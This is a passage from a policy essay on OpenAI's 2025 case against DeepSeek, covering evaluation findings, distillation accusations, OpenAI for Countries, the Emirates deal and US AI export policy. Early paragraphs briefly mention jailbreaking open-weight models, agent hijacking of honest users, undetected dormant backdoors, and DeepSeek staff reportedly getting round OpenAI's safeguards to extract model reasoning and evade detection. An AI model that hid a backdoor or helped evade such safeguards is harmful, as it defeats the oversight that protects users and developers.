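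According to the same assessment, anyone who runs an open-weight model can get round its safeguards, however robust they are. That applies to OpenAI's gpt-oss as much as to R1. A determined criminal therefore gains less from DeepSeek's weak safeguards than the jailbreak figures suggest. The hijacking results matter more, because the victim is an honest user who isn't trying to remove the safeguards.

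CAISI also came close to the charge of manipulation when it found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American ones. The rates were low. For one set of questions, Ticong reports 5 percent for V3.1's English answers and 12 percent for its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. CAISI ran the weights itself, so the slant must be in the model, and a user who downloads it gets the slant too. The Internet Governance Project was right that Lehane had blurred the distinction between the app and the model, but that distinction doesn't completely clear the model.

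Political slant falls far short of the sabotage Lehane warned of. NIST's summary lists no back door, but this is only mildly reassuring because a well-made one would stay dormant in ordinary tests. Sabotage remains an unproven possibility, as it was in March 2025. CAISI's next evaluation of DeepSeek, which tested the V4 Pro model, covered only ability and cost (CAISI, 2026).

### Distillation, the charge Lehane left out

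OpenAI's submission omits the best-documented accusation against DeepSeek, that it distilled OpenAI's models. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* that David Sacks, Trump's AI and crypto adviser, said in January 2025 that OpenAI had evidence of this. Lehane wrote the submission six weeks later.

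He may have left out any complaint that DeepSeek had trained on ChatGPT's answers because it would have looked awkward beside his chapter on copyright, which defends training AI on other people's work without their permission. The Internet Governance Project quoted a reader's comment that makes this point. The two cases differ legally because OpenAI's customers agree not to use its output to build competing models, but a newspaper whose articles were used to train GPT-4 might not find that distinction persuasive.

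OpenAI gave Congress more detail. It told the House committee that DeepSeek employees had got round its safeguards to extract the reasoning behind its models' answers, and had used OpenAI models to grade responses and filter training data. It also said it had seen its models' phrasing in R1. The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled American models and said DeepSeek staff had bought dozens of accounts under aliases. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the committee again, describing "ongoing efforts to free-ride" and "new, obfuscated methods" of avoiding detection, as quoted by the Taipei Times (2026). FDD's summary mentions unauthorised resellers and third-party routers that disguised where requests came from.

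(The committee made one other accusation that Lehane hadn't, about chips. It cited an estimate that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 from Nvidia. Half were H20s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the export rules, so the total proves little. The committee had firmer ground in Singapore, where the authorities charged three people in connection with illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.)

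In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA went further, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of "industrial-scale" distillation in a joint advisory. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies dated DeepSeek's campaigns to late 2024 and listed Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok as targets. They also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

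There is now little reason to doubt that DeepSeek distilled American models. The evidence isn't fully independent, because much of it comes from the account records of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) describes as champions of the investigation. But several rival companies reported the same pattern, and three agencies endorsed the finding.

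It is harder to say how much DeepSeek gained from distillation. The agencies called it "the core" of the six companies' strategy. Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, had thought it unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese developers keep up (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She explained that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy a whole model, and that Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative". The agencies may know more than she could learn from public information. But they counted requests, and even a count in the millions doesn't measure how much worse R1 would have been without them. American companies are getting better at blocking distillation, which may test the agencies' claim, since Chinese progress should slow if they are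 right.

It is also unsettled whether distillation is theft. The House committee called it unlawful, while Toner described it as a breach of the companies' terms of service. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. In July 2026, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter defending distillation as an essential technique and asking policymakers not to confuse it with taking data without authorisation.

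China rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington dismissed a similar White House memo in April 2026 as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. An embassy spokesman called the September advisory an attack on China's AI development. DeepSeek and the other five companies did not respond when reporters asked for comment.

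Even if the advisory is entirely accurate, it gives little support for describing DeepSeek as "state-controlled". The three agencies, which had far better sources than Lehane, wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that the government had ordered them.

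## Promoting American AI abroad, and the step to OpenAI for Countries

In response to DeepSeek, Lehane wanted to keep Chinese models out of data centres and get American AI to other countries before Chinese AI reached them. He also wanted the US government to help sell American AI abroad. Two months later, OpenAI itself began offering it to foreign governments through OpenAI for Countries.

### The case for "winning diffusion"

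Lehane argued that export policy should do more than hold China back. He said America should also be "winning diffusion", meaning that as much of the world as possible should share democratic values and build on "democratic infrastructure". He treated the diffusion of AI as a competition for customers, whereas the Biden administration had treated it as something to regulate.

Lehane gave no figures for his total market or for the part he thought America could win, the countries that prefer democratic rails. The sales analogy also has a flaw, because countries that already prefer American technology need the least persuading. His definition leaves out the undecided governments that are worth the most effort, such as one that would take a data centre from either side if the loan were cheap enough.

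He predicted that China would use its Belt and Road programme to spread systems like DeepSeek's "by coercing countries" that need AI tools and money for infrastructure, as he believed it had done with Huawei. But a poor country that accepts a loan usually does so because it likes the offer. Coercion may come later, once the country depends on Chinese equipment. If the attraction is money, warnings about DeepSeek won't counter it, and America has to offer money too.

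Lehane claimed, without citing a source, that "hundreds of billions of dollars in global funds" were waiting to go into AI infrastructure, and that Chinese-backed projects would get them if Washington was slow. It is hard to see which projects he had in mind, since China had few advanced chips to spare in early 2025. His urgency made more sense for AI models, which cost almost nothing to distribute.

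Lehane's main proposal for raising money was a Compact for AI among American allies and partners. Members would make it easier for AI projects to get capital and supplies, and agree on common standards for protecting data centres. For example, a Polish data centre might borrow from a Japanese pension fund and buy American chips with less paperwork, because all three governments accepted the same security rules. He hoped the compact would grow into a global network that could compete with China's "AI infrastructure alliances". He didn't say how much money the compact needed, or whether its members had to be democracies.

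Under the rest of Lehane's "commercial diplomacy" plan, American officials would encourage investment across borders, speak for American companies in standards bodies and urge foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth" policies. They would also coordinate worldwide bans on Huawei chips and other infrastructure aligned with the CCP. In his copyright chapter, Lehane asked them to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their legal regimes on American AI firms.

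The bans invite the same charge of protectionism that the Internet Governance Project made against his condition on Chinese models. The copyright request is awkward because the rules he complained about came from the European Union and a British government proposal. Democratic AI would therefore sometimes mean pressing elected governments to change their laws.

### OpenAI's own offer to governments

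On 7 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries as part of Stargate, its data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank, which had begun with a campus in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI said many countries wanted Stargates of their own. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* reported that OpenAI had heard this often at the AI summit in Paris that February, and pointed out that the company needed to expand abroad for its huge investments to pay off.

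| | Submission, March 2025 | OpenAI for Countries, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What countries build on | "Democratic rails" | "Democratic AI rails" |
| Data centres abroad | Washington sets security conditions for them | OpenAI helps the host country build them |
| ChatGPT | No part in the export plan | A customised version for citizens, especially for health and education |
| Local start-ups | Not covered in the export plan | A national fund with local and OpenAI money |
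| Investment | A Compact for AI eases access to capital among allies | Partner countries invest in expanding Stargate |
| Scale | As many countries as possible | Ten projects at first |
| The US government's part | Writes the democratic principles and sorts countries into tiers | Coordinates with OpenAI and controls exports |

The two documents are clearly related. Later in May, OpenAI published a paper on the programme's security that links to the March submission. One of the paper's three guiding principles is to build an international coalition "to promote U.S.-built democratic AI".

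OpenAI changed its description of democratic AI between March and May. The March version said users should be free to direct AI as they saw fit if they followed safety standards, and that governments should not use it to threaten other states. The May version omits both conditions but adds human rights and "democratic processes", and lists discouraging "the concentration of power" as a benefit. This wording partly addresses the earlier lack of any limit on private power, though OpenAI presented the benefit as a result of free competition and accepted no limit on itself.

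The bigger change was who would decide. Lehane had asked Washington to set out principles and use a "transparent process" to judge whether a country was ready for the top tier. Under OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI chose its partners and negotiated with them in private. Washington could still stop a deal by refusing to license the chips, and Axios reported that OpenAI would work closely with the government to decide where the technology could go. But export licensing mainly covers whether chips are safe in a country, not whether the country uses AI democratically, so that judgement fell largely to OpenAI, which was making the sale.

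Under the Belt and Road programme, China finances construction in other countries. OpenAI instead asked its partners to help pay for data centres in their own countries and to invest in Stargate, which the security paper places "here in the U.S." A rich oil state can afford this, but a country short of "nation-building infrastructure funds", the kind of country Lehane feared China would capture, probably can't. OpenAI would put some of its own capital into the start-up fund, but it didn't say how much.

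A host country would also lack full control over what it had paid for. OpenAI promised to support the "sovereignty" of national data by keeping it in local data centres. According to the security paper, however, nobody can access the models running there without OpenAI's direct approval, and OpenAI reviews the risks of each new model before deploying it because some may be unsuitable for certain sites. A ministry could therefore keep its citizens' health records in the country and still be refused the latest model by OpenAI.

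These precautions against theft are reasonable, but they leave the partner as a customer with a data centre, which is less than many governments mean by sovereign AI.

### The Emirates and the meaning of "democratic"

On 22 May 2025, nine days after the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, OpenAI announced the programme's first project, Stargate UAE. G42, the Emirati company that had given up its Huawei equipment to get American chips, would build a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The Emirates would in turn invest in Stargate in the United States.

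A gigawatt could run about 700,000 H100s, assuming each uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. That is 14 times the Diffusion Rule's basic country cap, and more than twice what the rule would have allowed a company like G42 to build in one country by 2027.

The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, not a democracy. It has no political parties, and criticising its rulers is a crime. OpenAI's definition of democratic AI doesn't mention elections, so the Emirates could meet the principles on free markets and on users' freedom to direct AI, at least for ordinary commercial uses. The ban on governments using AI to control their citizens is much harder to meet. Even if the government complied, Emiratis have no opposition party or free press to verify this.

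One answer is that the alternative is worse. Lehane told Axios that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, and that there was "a window" to get much of it to build on democratic AI. If the Emirates would otherwise build on Chinese technology, its residents may be better off with ChatGPT than with a model that repeats the Chinese government's line. This is a serious argument, but it would justify selling to almost any autocracy with a Chinese offer. It is also weaker for the Emirates, because G42 had already turned away from China to get American chips.

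OpenAI has also relied on its partnership with Washington, which it called the best way to advance democratic AI. In its principles for national security partnerships, which cover a different line of work, OpenAI admits that this isn't sufficient and that some important American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It writes that strategic alignment may count in such cases, but that individual rights, oversight and the risks of the particular use should also be considered.

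That position is more candid than the March submission, which treated each country as either committed to democratic AI or not. If OpenAI applied the same standard to data centres, it would have to explain what oversight exists in Abu Dhabi.

The most concrete safeguards concern the models. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) limits how far the company will adapt its products to a country. OpenAI says that in all deployments, including those under OpenAI for Countries, it will not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, or to be used to manipulate people or erode their participation in civic life. It also says that in ChatGPT and its other direct-to-consumer products, localisation may change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires an omission, ChatGPT will tell the user what type of information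 is missing and why.

If someone in Abu Dhabi asked ChatGPT about a jailed dissident and the law forbade an answer, they would learn that ChatGPT had withheld something for legal reasons, but not what it was. This is still censorship, though it is better than censoring silently. OpenAI's promise to disclose omissions also covers only the products it offers to consumers. If a ministry builds its own service on OpenAI's models, the broad prohibitions apply, but the ministry has no duty to tell users about omissions. OpenAI names no outside body to check compliance with these rules.

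The known government uses look mild so far. According to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026), Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, covering government services, energy, investment and education. In the first pilot, AI helps check applications to import food, and officials make the final decision. Faster food permits don't give a ruler much power over anyone, but a similar system for residence permits or policing might, and it could begin with the same technology.

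OpenAI also has a growing financial reason to judge the Emirates leniently. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reported that one of the four agreements involves Mubadala, a state investment fund. At about the same time, funds in the region were reportedly discussing investing in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. If they invest, OpenAI will be policing a customer that is also an investor.

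Stargate UAE went ahead without anyone publicly applying Lehane's test of whether a country uses AI to make its citizens freer. In practice, OpenAI now mostly uses "democratic" to describe the product and the country it comes from.

### Washington's export programme

In July 2025 the government took up the argument for selling American AI abroad in the export chapter of its AI Action Plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. The administration proposed to sell the country's "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications and standards, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". It warned that failing to meet these countries' demand would be an "unforced error" that would drive them to America's rivals.

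This is Lehane's reasoning without his condition that a country promise its citizens more freedom. A country must be willing to join and meet American security requirements. The chapter also calls for a diplomatic plan for "an AI global alliance", which sounds like the Compact for AI. But the alliance is meant to get allies to copy American export controls, while Lehane's compact was mainly about raising money and building things.

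President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on 23 July, the day the plan came out. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export programme. The department launched the programme on 21 October, the last day allowed, as described in Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. One of the order's stated aims, quoted by CyberScoop, is to get American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide.

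Under the programme, groups of companies assemble packages that cover every layer a foreign buyer might need: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The first round closed on 30 June 2026 with 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department chose a first group of 33. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that American diplomats will offer these packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that the companies get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI.) OpenAI is one of the programme's "anchor partners".

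OpenAI's own offer is weak for countries that can't pay for a data centre up front, and government loans could help them. To a government choosing between two loan offers, this financing matters more than any statement of democratic principles.

The main criticism is that the programme may subsidise deals that companies would have made anyway. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (June 2026) urged the administration to treat it as economic statecraft instead of a way to approve deals that industry already wants. Choices made since then partly support their concern. Salesforce, which sells business software, leads one of the 33 packages, but Stan reports that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it probably didn't need diplomatic help to start selling abroad.

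A second route, which opened for applications on 30 November, seems even more vulnerable to the criticism. Companies can apply for help with a single deal, and the U.S. Department of Commerce says groups using this route form in response to "a specific, identified export opportunity". By then a company has usually found its buyer. Federal help could still decide a close contest with a Chinese bidder, so the programme would do most good if officials had to show that such a rival existed. However, its published benefits go to any package officials choose, whether or not there is a Chinese rival.

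Democracy also counts for little in the government's other deals. In November 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to let Qatar, another Gulf monarchy, have advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). That same month, the department's new chip rule tightened access for Brazil, a democracy, because of the risk of diversion. Lehane would have weighed that risk too, but he also wanted a commitment to democratic AI.

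### Smaller deals, more countries

More than ten countries have joined OpenAI for Countries, but not all of them are getting Stargate. Chief AI Officer's *How OpenAI's "OpenAI for Countries" Initiative Drives Global AI Adoption*, a marketing blog, counted eleven, probably leaving out the most recent. Estonia uses ChatGPT in schools. According to Constantin's *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (2026), Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free ChatGPT Plus. Chile joined on 17 November with a non-binding memorandum that commits neither side to invest or buy anything.

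OpenAI noted in its announcement that the Commerce Department's export programme supports the Chilean agreement. The agreement is modest for something backed by a national export strategy. It covers some training for civil servants, help for start-ups and AI for the science ministry's paperwork.

George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now heads OpenAI for Countries, still wants data centres and has courted Canada for them. But in OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), he emphasised the use of AI. Among the more than 70 countries with the highest ChatGPT use, some use three times as much of its advanced reasoning per person as others. A government can narrow that gap with training and subscriptions, which are much cheaper than a gigawatt of chips and bring OpenAI customers sooner.

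### The competition in open-weight models

Lehane also wanted to spread American technology by giving some of it away. He called the argument over open and closed models "a false choice", and wrote that both kinds could encourage "the building of AI on American rails". For example, a developer in Nairobi who starts with a free American model may write software around it, learn how it behaves and later pay for a stronger model from the same company.

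OpenAI had little to offer in open-weight models in March 2025. It had not released the weights of a major language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and did not do so again until gpt-oss in August 2025. The metaphor of rails also fits open weights badly, because a developer can run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips, or switch from an American model to a Chinese one in an afternoon if the software around it is simple.

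The administration agreed with Lehane about the stakes. The Action Plan says that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research and therefore have "geostrategic value". It calls for America to have "leading open models founded on American values", but leaves each developer to decide whether to release one. Its main measures are to help researchers and start-ups get computing power and to encourage small businesses to use open models, which gives a company like OpenAI little reason to release its best models openly.

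By December 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, though the best closed American models were still some months ahead of them. Governments that want the most capable AI therefore have good reason to buy American, though OpenAI or another company would keep control of the model. If they want to hold the weights themselves and keep using them whatever the US government or an American company decides, their best options are Chinese.
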